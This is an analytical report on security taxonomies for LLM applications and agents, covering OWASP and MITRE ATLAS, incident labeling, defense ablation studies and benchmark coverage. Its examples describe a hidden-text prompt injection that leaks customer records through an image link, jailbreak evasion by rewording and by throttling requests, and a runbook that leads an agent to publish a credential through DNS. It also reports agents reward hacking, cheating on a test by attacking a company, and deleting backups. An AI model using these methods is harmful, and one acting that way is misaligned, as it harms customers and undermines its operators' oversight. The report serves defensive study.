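The search also excluded most vendor advisories and hacker conference talks, where much practical security work appears. An empty cell therefore means only that these 116 papers contain no defense for it, and a company may use one. Filled cells also require caution because they record what a defense is claimed to address, and none of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests an attack that crosses sessions.

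The broader imbalance is more convincing than the individual cells. Chu relaxed the entry requirements for recent papers with few citations if they addressed a neglected area, which let in 26 papers. Even so, slow attacks on the highest layers made up only 6.3 percent of placements.

### Harm without an attacker

The ATLAS matrix has a column for each of an intruder's goals. But in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to cheat on a test, with no outside attacker directing them.

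Chu distinguishes several ways an agent can cause harm unprompted. In reward hacking, the agent finds an unintended way to maximize the measure its developer trained it on. In goal misgeneralization, it has learned a goal that suited its training but not the setting where it now works. For example, an agent that behaves well on a programmer's test server may act differently on a live system with customers' data. An agent's behavior can also drift as it accumulates unrepresentative experiences in its memory. In one simulation Chu cites, behavior drifted significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though Chu treats that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

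Chu compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals. The employee passes every background check and does valuable work until an unusual situation exposes the misunderstanding.

OWASP's agentic list has an entry for this, called Rogue Agents. When it announced the list, OWASP (2025) associated the entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, gives the example of an agent that optimizes costs and deletes the backups. The recommended controls include sandboxing, behavior monitoring, and a kill switch.

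Older entries also cover part of the backup case. Excessive Agency would lead a developer to ask whether the agent needed access to backups. It helps less if deleting old backups is part of the agent's job, because the permission is then necessary and only the judgment is wrong. Misinformation would apply if the agent reported that the backups were safe, but it would not cover the deletion. Unbounded Consumption might apply to the customer service agents that kept passing cases to one another, but only if the waste was large enough for someone to notice.

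Harm without an attacker has had a fairly direct category, Rogue Agents, since December 2025, but that category covers very different problems. By Aikido's definition, a rogue agent may be either compromised or misaligned. A better input filter might have prevented a hidden instruction from taking over the agent, but it would not help if the agent misunderstood its goal, because there would be no malicious input to filter. A company that installed the filter and marked Rogue Agents as covered would have done nothing about agents that misunderstand their goals.

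Even misaligned agents need more than one kind of monitoring. As Chu explains, a company can detect gradual drift by comparing an agent's behavior over many sessions. The same comparison would miss a dormant trigger, because the agent behaves normally until the trigger fires.

The scores from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that guidance is thinnest in this area. Their lowest-scoring category was non-determinism, a model's tendency to respond differently to the same input. Even without an attacker, a non-deterministic agent may pass a test one day and take a harmful action in the same situation the next. The highest-scoring framework in this category, the Defense Department toolkit, averaged only 1.68.

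Many organizations separate security, which deals with attackers, from safety, which deals with systems that behave badly on their own. A company with a good safety process may therefore have a row for the cost-cutting agent in another department's table. This division works less well for agents, because the same permission controls and activity logs serve both security and safety, and someone looking at deleted backups may not know at first whether an attacker was involved.

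### Extending the lists

Frameworks are extended by adding missing categories, and OWASP's agentic list adds many of them. Besides Rogue Agents, it includes memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through automated systems with growing effect. These entries cover slow attacks, threats between agents, and harm without an attacker, at least by name. OWASP links them to incidents and describes none of them as theoretical.

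MITRE has concentrated on speed. It has moved ATLAS to monthly releases and produced its first Rapid Response Report, part of a process for analyzing major incidents as they occur. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that MITRE's collaboration with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, had developed or updated more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies.

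*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) combines attacks and harmful content in one broad taxonomy. It has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, along with 25 categories of harmful content, and Cisco promises to update it as new threats appear. The taxonomy lists each technique under one objective for readers' convenience, but the authors warn that a technique often serves several objectives or forms a step in a longer attack.

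Chang and colleagues also rated the older frameworks on seven dimensions. For systems with several agents and tools, they gave ATLAS a "no" and OWASP a "partial". They gave their own framework a "yes" on all seven dimensions. These are a company's ratings of its own product and its alternatives. The ATLAS rating also conflicts with an audit published within months of theirs, in which Nguyen and colleagues ranked ATLAS first of 16 frameworks on the exploitation of trust between agents, with an average score of 2.09. The audits may disagree because one looked for a dedicated section while the other also gave credit for indirect advice.

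The AI System Threat Vector Taxonomy is broader still, with nine categories and 53 sub-threats that include bias, drift and unreliable outputs, none of which needs an attacker. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reports classifying all 133 of the 2025 incidents it examined. This shows that people can categorize an incident after it has happened. One of the nine categories is Misuse, which would fit a great many events, and a company can't tell from that label which control would have prevented the incident.

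ATLAS's record of keeping up with new attacks by adding entries is fairly encouraging, at least for individual techniques. Between September 2025 and February 2026, MITRE added 28 techniques and sub-techniques and nine case studies, or about three new entries per case study. From February to July, it added 38 entries and 26 case studies, or about one and a half per case study. If that trend is real, newly described attacks increasingly rely on techniques that ATLAS already names. But two intervals are too few to be sure, and MITRE may have been catching up on older incidents.

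OWASP moves more slowly. About 20 months passed between the second and third editions of its LLM list, and the agentic list took more than a year to prepare. Companies then need time to read a new list, choose controls and install them. In research by Cisco, only 29 percent of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. Chang and colleagues concede that security measures can become obsolete before anyone implements them.

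Extending the taxonomy has already reached a limit at the level of detail where attacks differ most. Below its sub-techniques, Cisco's taxonomy has a level for procedures, the specific instructions and tools that attackers use. Chang and colleagues decided not to catalog procedures comprehensively because there are too many and they change too quickly.

The number of possible combinations grows even faster. The 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the July 2026 release of ATLAS form 15,753 possible pairs, not counting order or longer sequences. Many of these pairs would make no sense as attacks, but MITRE could not examine them all and add a row for each useful one. Instead, it records combinations in its case studies after someone has used them.

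## Incidents that fit several categories

An attack that combines techniques may have no category of its own but still fit several existing ones. This is common with the OWASP list because its categories include causes (Prompt Injection), consequences (Sensitive Information Disclosure), design faults (Excessive Agency) and components (Vector and Embedding Weaknesses), and a single incident can involve all four.

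### Rules for a good taxonomy

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, set criteria for judging a taxonomy, including one against this kind of overlap. The technology site CTOvision lists three of the criteria in a review with the same title. Classes should be mutually exclusive, so that no incident fits more than one, and exhaustive, so that every incident has a place. They should also be unambiguous, which is difficult in a field where research papers use the names of attacks inconsistently.

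The entries in OWASP's list overlap, and the list can't cover every risk because it is limited to ten critical ones.

Older taxonomies dealt with overlap by classifying each incident in several ways. *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions* (Lindqvist and Jonsson, 1997) classified intrusions by both technique and result, and introduced the term "dimension" for such a basis of classification. A burglary, for example, can be classified by its technique, a broken window, and by its result, stolen jewelry. Hansman's *A Taxonomy of Network and Computer Attack Methodologies* used four dimensions. *Using a "Common Language" for Computer Security Incident Information*, a later handbook chapter by Howard and Meunier, has separate fields for the attacker, objective, tool, vulnerability, action, target and unauthorized result.

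Incident responders often accept that categories overlap. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, meant for incident response teams, warns that an incident can involve several of its classes. It advises organizations to use only the main categories when communicating with each other, because finer ones would cause confusion, and it questions whether finer ones are worth the analysis even for internal use. The *Reference Incident Classification Taxonomy* (2018) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also accepts that there are different ways to classify security incidents.

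OWASP also has a good reason to let its entries overlap. A developer who maintains a vector index will look for an entry about vector indexes, and a privacy officer will look for one about leaks. If the entries couldn't overlap, OWASP would have to file a leak caused by prompt injection under either leaks or prompt injection, and anyone who looked under the other entry would miss it. Overlap does little harm when people read the list for advice, but it causes more problems when a company uses the entries to assign work or count incidents.

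### One support ticket under four entries

Suppose a company's support staff use an agent that reads customers' tickets and drafts replies. An attacker submits a ticket with white text on a white background, telling the agent to look up another customer's record and put it in the web address of an image.

When an employee opens the ticket, the agent follows the instructions and includes the image link in its draft. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, which sends the full address, including the record, to the attacker's server without anyone clicking. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also used an image that loaded automatically.

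The invented incident fits four entries in the 2026 list. The controls below are ones a reader of each entry might choose, and the owners are typical of a large company.

| Entry | Why the incident fits | Control | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Hidden text in the ticket redirected the agent | Screen tickets for instructions | AI team |
| Excessive Agency | The agent could open records unrelated to the ticket | Limit lookups to the customer who sent the ticket | Accounts and permissions team |
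| Improper Output Handling | The help desk page loaded a link written by the model | Remove outside links before display | Web team |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | A customer's record reached a stranger | Check the agent's output for personal data | Privacy team |

The incident fits Improper Output Handling more clearly than it would have under the previous edition because, according to Invicti, OWASP has extended that entry to software that automatically fetches links in a model's output. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses could also apply if the agent had found the record through a search index shared by all customers, as could Hidden Context Exposure if the attacker had first extracted the agent's tool descriptions to learn how lookups work.

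Each of the four teams can reasonably see the incident as another team's responsibility. The AI team can argue that no filter catches every hidden instruction and that the agent should never have been able to open the record. The permissions team can reply that the incident began with the ticket and that the agent had only the access of the employee using it.

The permissions team may have followed standard advice. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary of the new edition, includes OWASP's recommendation to run tools with the user's permissions instead of the agent's. This works well when the user is a customer who can see only one account. In the example, the user is an employee who may see every account, so the limit on access has to come from the ticket.

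The web team built a page that displays replies correctly and may consider their content somebody else's responsibility. The privacy team may hear of the leak only afterwards, when its job is to notify the affected customer. It has no authority to change the agent.

Either limiting the lookups or removing the link would have prevented this leak, so each team can point to another team's control that would have been enough. The teams may all wait for one another, or one may fix its own part and close the case under its own category. If the web team does this by removing outside links, the agent can still open every record, and the company will have no incident recorded under Excessive Agency.

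A list with exclusive entries would assign the incident to one team and leave the other three without a record of it. Howard and Meunier's fields work better. The tool is the text in the ticket, the target is the customer's record, and the result is disclosure of information. The vulnerability field needs two values, one for the agent's broad access and one for the page that loads outside links, so a reviewer can see that two repairs are needed. A company could get much of this benefit from OWASP's list by recording every entry that fits and making one person responsible for the whole case.

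OWASP already gives incidents several labels in its quarterly reviews. In its review of the third quarter of 2026, it matches each incident to both the LLM list and the agentic list. An earlier review covered a breach of Mexican government agencies, in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits, and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. According to Claw Times, OWASP's labels for the breach included Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure and the agentic list's entry on tool misuse.

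After reviewing six cases from the second quarter, OWASP recommended restricting tools and credentials, monitoring what agents do, and keeping a record of where inputs came from. Each of these measures applies to more than one entry.

### The incident data behind the 2026 ranking

The choice of label also affects statistics. For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Steve Wilson of OWASP told ReversingLabs that the project built programs to classify the records. Of those records, 6,639, or 86 percent, had enough detail to classify.

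The project's leaders limited incidents to a quarter of the weight because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data should not override the judgment of hundreds of people. This was still enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the data differed widely.

The practitioner and incident-data rankings differed most over Misinformation, which practitioners placed near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident data. It rose two places. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's commentary, concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A count of incidents supports only the claim that such failures are common, since it gives a costly breach the same weight as a trivial error.

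Prompt injection shows the opposite pattern. It came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP can't have simply averaged the two rankings, because an incident rank of 11 or worse would have given prompt injection an average of at least 3.5, probably behind Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed. The project presumably combined scores instead, with prompt injection far enough ahead in the vote to stay first.

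OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the public count understates the danger.

This is compatible with OWASP's advice to assume that every model will eventually be fooled, because a company can fail to stop an injection and still prevent the harm. If the fooled agent can't reach anything valuable, the company has little to report. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth made a similar point to ReversingLabs, arguing that tight permissions can turn a breach into a log entry.

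Even so, the low count alone can't show that defenses reduced the number of incidents. Invicti treats it as a measure of defensive spending, but it would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or if victims rarely noticed it. In the support ticket example, the employee sees a draft reply with a broken image and may not suspect an attack. To separate these possibilities, OWASP would need to know how many injections attackers attempted and how many the defenses stopped. Companies might have these figures in their logs, but a public list of vulnerabilities or harms is unlikely to include them.

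### Whether the labels lowered the count

Another possible explanation is that the incidents were recorded under other categories. A report of the support ticket leak might begin with the stolen record and mention the hidden text only briefly, if the investigators found it at all. Someone who had to choose a single label could easily choose Sensitive Information Disclosure.

The way an analyst labels incidents could greatly change the totals for each category. In an invented set of 100 incidents, 60 begin with prompt injection. Forty of those end in a leak, and in the other 20 an agent deletes files it should not have been able to access. The remaining 40 incidents are leaks with ordinary causes. If the analyst gives each incident one label, based on its consequence, the totals are 80 for Sensitive Information Disclosure, 20 for Excessive Agency and none for Prompt Injection. If the analyst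 gives the same incidents every label that fits, the total for Prompt Injection is 60.

OWASP's classifiers may have filed incidents by consequence, but this is a conjecture because it depends on how they assigned labels. Wilson reports in ReversingLabs that software did the sorting, but doesn't say whether an incident could receive more than one label or which label took priority.

Some of the results fit the explanation that the classifier looked only at consequences. Misinformation, which ranked near the top of the incident data, is a consequence, and a database of AI harm naturally records consequences. Excessive Agency also ranked high, which is harder to explain because it is a design fault that such a classifier should have missed too. But a report that an agent deleted files practically describes Excessive Agency, whereas a hidden instruction may leave no trace in the report.

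OWASP's quarterly reviews also count against the conjecture because they give incidents multiple labels, though people can label a handful of selected cases more carefully than software can label thousands. Multiple labels are also feasible for thousands of incidents. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 incidents, allows several OWASP entries for each one and grades its records as curated, reviewed or automatic. It is close in size to OWASP's collection, but that doesn't establish that OWASP used it.

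Automatic sorting adds some error. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection. It found that the model agreed with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT still expects some incidents to be misclassified. It also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample, which better classifiers wouldn't fix.

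OWASP could test whether labeling explains the low count of prompt injection incidents by randomly sampling incidents labeled Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency and recording how each began. If many began with an injected instruction, labeling explains at least part of the low count. If few did, and the reports were detailed enough to tell, the remaining explanations would be strong defenses, rare attacks and unnoticed attacks.

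## What tests show about controls matched to one category

Incident records rarely include the attacks that a control stopped. Researchers can judge a control more directly with an ablation study, in which they attack versions of the same application that differ only in their controls. They can use the results to check a table that pairs controls with attack categories. If a control belongs to one category, adding it should stop the attacks in that category without affecting attacks in the others.

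### Four versions of one chatbot

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, ran such a study on simulated chatbots. Commercial attack simulators usually report one overall coverage figure, which doesn't tell a company which of its controls stopped which attack. Maiorano therefore built four versions:

- The version with no defenses repeats the user's prompt, reveals its system prompt when asked for it verbatim, gives out planted credentials and lets anyone list its tools.
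- The version with only a refusal filter compares each request with eight text patterns typical of known jailbreaks, and refuses if one matches.
- The version with only budget limits caps the length of responses, offers a single model and accepts at most five requests per second from one internet address.
- The full set combines the filter and the limits. It also requires a login to list the tools and removes credentials and personal data from prompts and responses.

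All four versions are small programs with scripted behavior, and none contains a language model. Before the first run, Maiorano fixed a set of 17 probes, or scripted attacks, in five categories of OWASP's 2025 list. The scanning software tried each probe at several addresses on the target and counted every sign of a weakness as a finding, so one probe could produce several findings. Each version had the same counts in all ten of its runs.

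| Category in the 2025 list | Probes | No defenses | Refusal filter only | Budget limits only | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection (jailbreaks) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

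The refusal filter removed all 15 findings for jailbreaks and system prompt leakage, the two categories it was meant for, but none of the 25 findings in other categories.

The totals fall from 40 to zero across versions that don't each build on the last. The version with budget limits has no refusal filter, so the fall from 25 to 6 compares two different defenses and doesn't show the effect of adding one to the other.

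Maiorano concludes that only the full set closes Excessive Agency. The probes in that category looked for tools that the chatbot exposed without a login, and only the full set required a login. The login might have been enough by itself, but no tested version had only the login. A login also wouldn't address most of what OWASP means by Excessive Agency. In the support ticket example, the agent was already authorized to use the tool that looked up customers' records.

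The scanner also ran 21 older modules, most of them for conventional web attacks. With their findings included, the full set of controls reduced the total only from 78 to 37. Most of the remaining 37 were false alarms from a module that mistook the chatbot's refusals for successful attacks, so the breakdown by category was more accurate than the total.

### A cost limit that stopped other attacks

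Maiorano expected the budget limits to stop only Unbounded Consumption. They also removed every finding for jailbreaks, information disclosure and system prompt leakage, even though nothing in that version examines the content of prompts.

Probes failed because of the limit of five requests per second. The scanner sent them in quick succession from one address, and once it exceeded the limit, the chatbot rejected further requests regardless of their content. The disclosure probes needed several steps, and the limit interrupted them before the step that would have leaked the data. Single-prompt jailbreaks failed if they happened to follow a burst of other requests.

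A company that chose the rate limit to control costs would probably mark it only under Unbounded Consumption. If the company later raised the limit for its heaviest users, the team responsible for costs would approve the change, and nobody would see a reason to retest for leaks. Maiorano warns that removing the limit could bring back a risk nobody had associated with it, without anyone noticing.

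A many-to-many table could record these effects, as MITRE does when it links query limits to 16 techniques. But also marking the limit as a control for jailbreaks and disclosure would exaggerate what it does. In a later test, Maiorano paused for 300 milliseconds between requests, which kept them below the limit. The version with budget limits then blocked none of 60 attack prompts, compared with at least 98 percent without the pause.

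The rate limit had stopped a fast scanner, but a person typing the same jailbreaks by hand would never have reached it. Removing it would mainly help attackers who need speed, for example to try hundreds of prompts or extract many records. Patient attackers could already get through, even though the first test had reported no findings in those categories.

The study can't show whether controls strengthen each other. For instance, a rate limit might make a refusal filter more effective by slowing down an attacker who tries one rewording after another. To measure such effects, Maiorano would have to test the controls in combination. The full set of six controls has 64 possible on/off combinations.

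### The refusal filter and new wording

The refusal filter's perfect score on jailbreaks also depended on the choice of probes. At least five of the six used a trick that the filter had a pattern for, such as a persona called "Do Anything Now", a fake developer mode or a request encoded in Base64. The test therefore mostly measured whether the filter caught the kinds of attacks it was built to recognize.

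For a harder test, Maiorano collected 60 attack templates and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, paraphrase each one five times. The table shows how many the filter blocked.

| Category | Original templates blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 | 5 of 100 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 2 of 8 | 0 of 40 |
| The other three categories | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |

The result for the original jailbreaks is more informative, because a filter that seemed to stop this category of attack missed 16 of 20 templates before anyone reworded them. With so few templates, the margin of error is wide, but even the upper end of Maiorano's 95 percent confidence interval is a block rate of 42 percent.

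A further drop for paraphrases was almost guaranteed, because Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the trigger words in the originals and the filter works by looking for such words. Real attackers would do the same, so the test is realistic for keyword filters, but it provides little evidence about filters that try to judge a prompt's meaning. Maiorano reports that the drop for jailbreaks is statistically significant (p = 0.04). That calculation treats the 100 paraphrases as independent even though they come in groups of five, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept the original intent.

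The full set, which had no findings in the first test, blocked the same number of prompts as the filter alone and let through 54 of the 60 originals. Some of those 54 might not have caused harm, because the full set also removes sensitive data from responses, which the test didn't count as blocking. But in the chat itself, the refusal filter was the only control that responded to what the attacker wrote.

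In Maiorano's test, budget limits blocked none of the prompts, original or paraphrased, so their block rate could not have fallen. Maiorano cites the lack of a drop as evidence that budget limits resist paraphrasing. A cap on response length probably does work regardless of wording, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

Maiorano also put a real model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defenses. The block rates stayed the same, but Maiorano cautions against concluding in general that Gemini's safety training added nothing. The scoring is another reason for doubt, because it counted a response as blocked only if it contained the filter's own refusal phrase or an error code for a rejected request. If Gemini refused in different words, the test would have recorded the attack as getting through.

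The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial products. The filter was deliberately simple, and a better one would probably block more. A single model wrote the paraphrases, and the simulated targets could not represent the other five OWASP categories, such as data poisoning.

### What public benchmarks test

A company can get a larger and more independent set of attacks from a public benchmark, a shared collection of test cases for comparing systems. But benchmarks also concentrate on particular kinds of attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what six benchmarks cover.

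The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract every attack on a deployed model from 932 research papers published from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks, then built a taxonomy with 507 entries at its lowest level. Of these, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The other 106 come from the wider security literature or from reasoning about possible threats.

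To compare the benchmarks, Iyer and colleagues placed the 507 entries on a grid. The rows are the attacker's aims, and the columns are the layers of defense the attack gets past. For example, an encoded request gets past input filters, so it belongs under obfuscation. The numbers below are taxonomy entries, and the letters mark what the three main benchmarks test (H for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo).

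| Aim | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors and 18 attack methods, all aimed at making a model produce forbidden content. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test agents that read malicious instructions in outside data. Together, the three cover six of the 24 cells. The other three benchmarks in the audit, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, cover no additional cells.

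The coverage figure depends heavily on how one counts. HarmBench only partially covers two of the six cells, direct instructions and images or sound, and without them the total is four of 24, or 17 percent. But the six cells contain 409 of the 507 taxonomy entries, so the same benchmarks cover about 81 percent of entries. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because a cell may have few entries only because researchers have neglected it. This objection to counting entries is reasonable, but counting cells gives them all equal weight, including five for which the taxonomy has no attacks.

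One of those five is the theft of information through indirect injection, which both InjecAgent and AgentDojo test. The hidden text in the support ticket would also belong there. Such attacks exist, so the zero must result from how the team sorted the entries. The grid also has no dimension for time, so it can't show the gap Chu found, a lack of benchmarks for slow attacks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, so Iyer and colleagues are wrong to state that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. Only HarmBench shares no cells with the other two.

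The empty row for service disruption is the most important gap for many companies. Iyer and colleagues cite OverThink, an attack that makes a model generate up to 46 times as much hidden reasoning while still answering correctly. The user might notice nothing, but the company would pay for the extra computation. Another attack, ThinkTrap, reduced a service to 1 percent of its capacity with five requests per minute. The rate limit in Maiorano's study would allow 60 times as many. The cap on response length might have reduced the damage, but the study counted Unbounded Consumption as closed without testing an attack of this kind in any of its 17 probes.

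The column for model internals is also untested. One such attack alters the probabilities from which a model chooses its next word, so that the model can't begin a refusal. On a set of harmful requests, it succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for GCG, a well-known attack that benchmarks do include. The lack of testing matters mainly to companies that release their models or run them where outsiders can reach the internals, because many of these attacks need more access than an ordinary user has.

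The audit also found that researchers use different names for the same attack. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string of characters that breaks a model's safety training when added to a prompt, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Another attack, AutoDAN, appears under 11 names in 259 papers. A team that collected attacks by name could therefore mistake repeated tests of one method for tests of many.

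A single name can also cover very different attacks. Sixty of the taxonomy's entries each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest, for subtle changes to images, contains 126.

The counts in individual cells are approximate. People who checked 200 of the automatic classifications agreed with 92 percent, but a second language model put only 80.5 percent of the same attacks in the same cell. The collection is also incomplete. It included eight of 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey, although the techniques from the other 18 appeared in papers it did include. The empty row and column are more reliable because the team mapped the benchmarks by reading their documentation. The audit covered only public benchmarks, so private tests may fill some of these gaps.

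### The precedent of ATT&CK coverage

Companies were measuring coverage long before they had language models to protect. Many use MITRE's ATT&CK catalog to judge their detection products, which raise an alert when activity on a company's computers matches a rule. The vendor labels each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it is meant to detect, and a technique with at least one rule usually counts as covered.

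Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, tested whether this figure is a good measure of security. They found that at least 19 vendors had used ATT&CK in their advertising. They then examined the October 2022 versions of 2,251 rules from three commercial products.

Carbon Black's rules covered 55 percent of the 191 techniques, Splunk's 52 percent and Elastic's 48 percent. But many rules produced alerts that analysts would probably treat as low priority. When Virkud and colleagues kept only rules the vendors rated as high risk or above, coverage fell to 25 percent for Splunk and 26 percent for Elastic. Carbon Black doesn't publish comparable risk scores.

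A single rule can also count toward coverage of several techniques. One Splunk rule looks for certain Windows processes that start PowerShell, a tool for running commands, and is labeled with six techniques. Carbon Black, by contrast, had 142 rules for one technique, which together count no more toward coverage than a single rule would.

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. This was often sensible. Some techniques take place outside the company's computers, such as reading about its staff on social media, and for 14 of them MITRE warns that the suggested detection works poorly. Virkud and colleagues conclude that a vendor who tried to cover every technique might have to add bad rules. A product can therefore be better even if it covers fewer techniques.

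The labels were also inconsistent. The team found 37 specific threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two products named in their rules. The vendors often labeled rules for the same threat with different techniques, and the choices could be equally valid. Two products that claim to cover the same technique may therefore detect different attacks. Virkud and colleagues consider ATT&CK useful for explaining an alert but a poor measure of what a product can detect.

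Their data are now four years old, but similar problems persist. In *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, Markovic (2026) reports on research that found that 47 percent of 14,652 detections needed fixing.

MITRE's *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) divides each attack technique into implementations, or different ways of carrying it out. For example, an intruder who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use PowerShell, edit the registry or call a built-in scheduling command. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is two out of eight, but an ordinary heatmap would show the technique in green, as covered.

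Feffer also rates each detection on robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard the detection is for an attacker to avoid. A rule that looks for a particular file name is not very robust because the attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well the detection separates malicious activity from normal activity. A robust rule can still produce so many false alarms that analysts ignore it.

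MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied these measures to the behavior of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies have linked to the Chinese government. The case study showed that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision. This test is more demanding than counting labels because it measures whether the rules would detect a known group's methods.

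The same measures would have described Maiorano's refusal filter more accurately than a closed category did. Its implementation coverage for jailbreaks was four out of 20, and its robustness was low because an attacker could avoid it by changing a few words. The comparison has limits because nobody can list all the ways to phrase a jailbreak, whereas MITRE can list the main ways to schedule a task in Windows. The filter's score therefore depends on which 20 prompts someone chose. A buyer still learns much more from that score than from a mark in the Prompt Injection row, especially if the vendor didn't choose the prompts.

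## Why every control can pass its part of an attack

Measuring how many versions of a technique a control detects makes sense if some step of the attack is recognizable. A chained attack, also called a compositional attack, may have no such step, because its harm comes from combining actions that may each look acceptable alone.

### A credential in a DNS record

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from everyday maintenance. A runbook, a written procedure for routine operations, tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names and addresses. The value is actually the server's API credential, a secret that lets software log in to a service. Whoever controls the domain can then read the credential from the record.

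Suppose the company has four controls, each chosen for a different attack category.

| Control | What it examines | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Text that enters the model's context | A runbook with an ordinary maintenance step |
| Output filter | Text that leaves the model, compared with known formats of secrets | Letters and digits labeled as a check value |
| Tool-permission check | The tool and the agent's permissions | A permitted file read and a permitted DNS update |
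| Rate limit | The number of calls per second | Two calls |

All four controls can work as designed without raising an alarm. If the company set the injection detector to flag every instruction in a document, it would flag every runbook, because runbooks consist of instructions. The output filter may never receive the value if it checks only replies to the user, because the value leaves in a tool call. The permission check correctly finds that the agent may use both tools, but permission to read a value doesn't include permission to publish it.

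Better versions of these controls could stop the leak. A filter with a list of the company's real credentials would catch this one unless the agent had encoded it. The company could also keep credentials out of files that the agent can read. Both measures require someone to know in advance which values are secret and where they are.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the attack based on a known vulnerability from 2025, using a synthetic value and a DNS tool with no real effect. They turned off their defense, AGATE, and ran the test once on each of two agent platforms. Both agents put the value in the DNS request, but two runs are too few to estimate how often agents make this mistake.

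Disguising the secret as a checksum, a short code for verifying files, may have helped the attack succeed. Both platforms carried out the transfer in the test that used this disguise. In four other tests, where the value was openly a credential, both stopped the attack or removed the secret. The tasks differed in other ways too, so Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the result to the disguise alone.

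A defense can recognize the DNS attack by connecting its two calls, which means checking where the value came from and who can read the place it went. An ideal defense would reach the same verdict however the attacker divided the work into steps. Zhang and colleagues call this property decomposition invariance and describe it as a research goal that their experiments don't establish.

### The arithmetic of layers

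Companies usually deal with imperfect controls by installing several. The numbers below are illustrative, but they show when this works.

Suppose three controls each examine the whole attack and each misses 10 percent of attacks. Suppose also that their misses are independent, so an attack that gets past one control is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attacks, or 0.1 percent, get past all three.

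Now suppose the attacker splits the attack so that each control receives a step it cannot distinguish from normal work. The 10 percent miss rate no longer applies, because each control will stop its step only as often as it stops normal work by mistake. If each control has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, all three let the attack through with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

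| What the three controls can recognize | Attacks that pass all three | Ordinary tasks that pass all three |
|---|---|---|
| Each recognizes 90% of attacks | 0.1% | 86% |
| One recognizes 90%, and the other two cannot distinguish their steps from normal work | 9% | 86% |
| None can distinguish its step from normal work | 86% | 86% |

In the bottom row, the controls stop attacks as often as they stop legitimate tasks. With ten such controls, 60 percent of attacks would still pass, and 40 percent of legitimate tasks would be stopped. The company would need 135 to bring the share of successful attacks back down to 0.1 percent, and by then 99.9 percent of legitimate tasks would set off at least one alarm.

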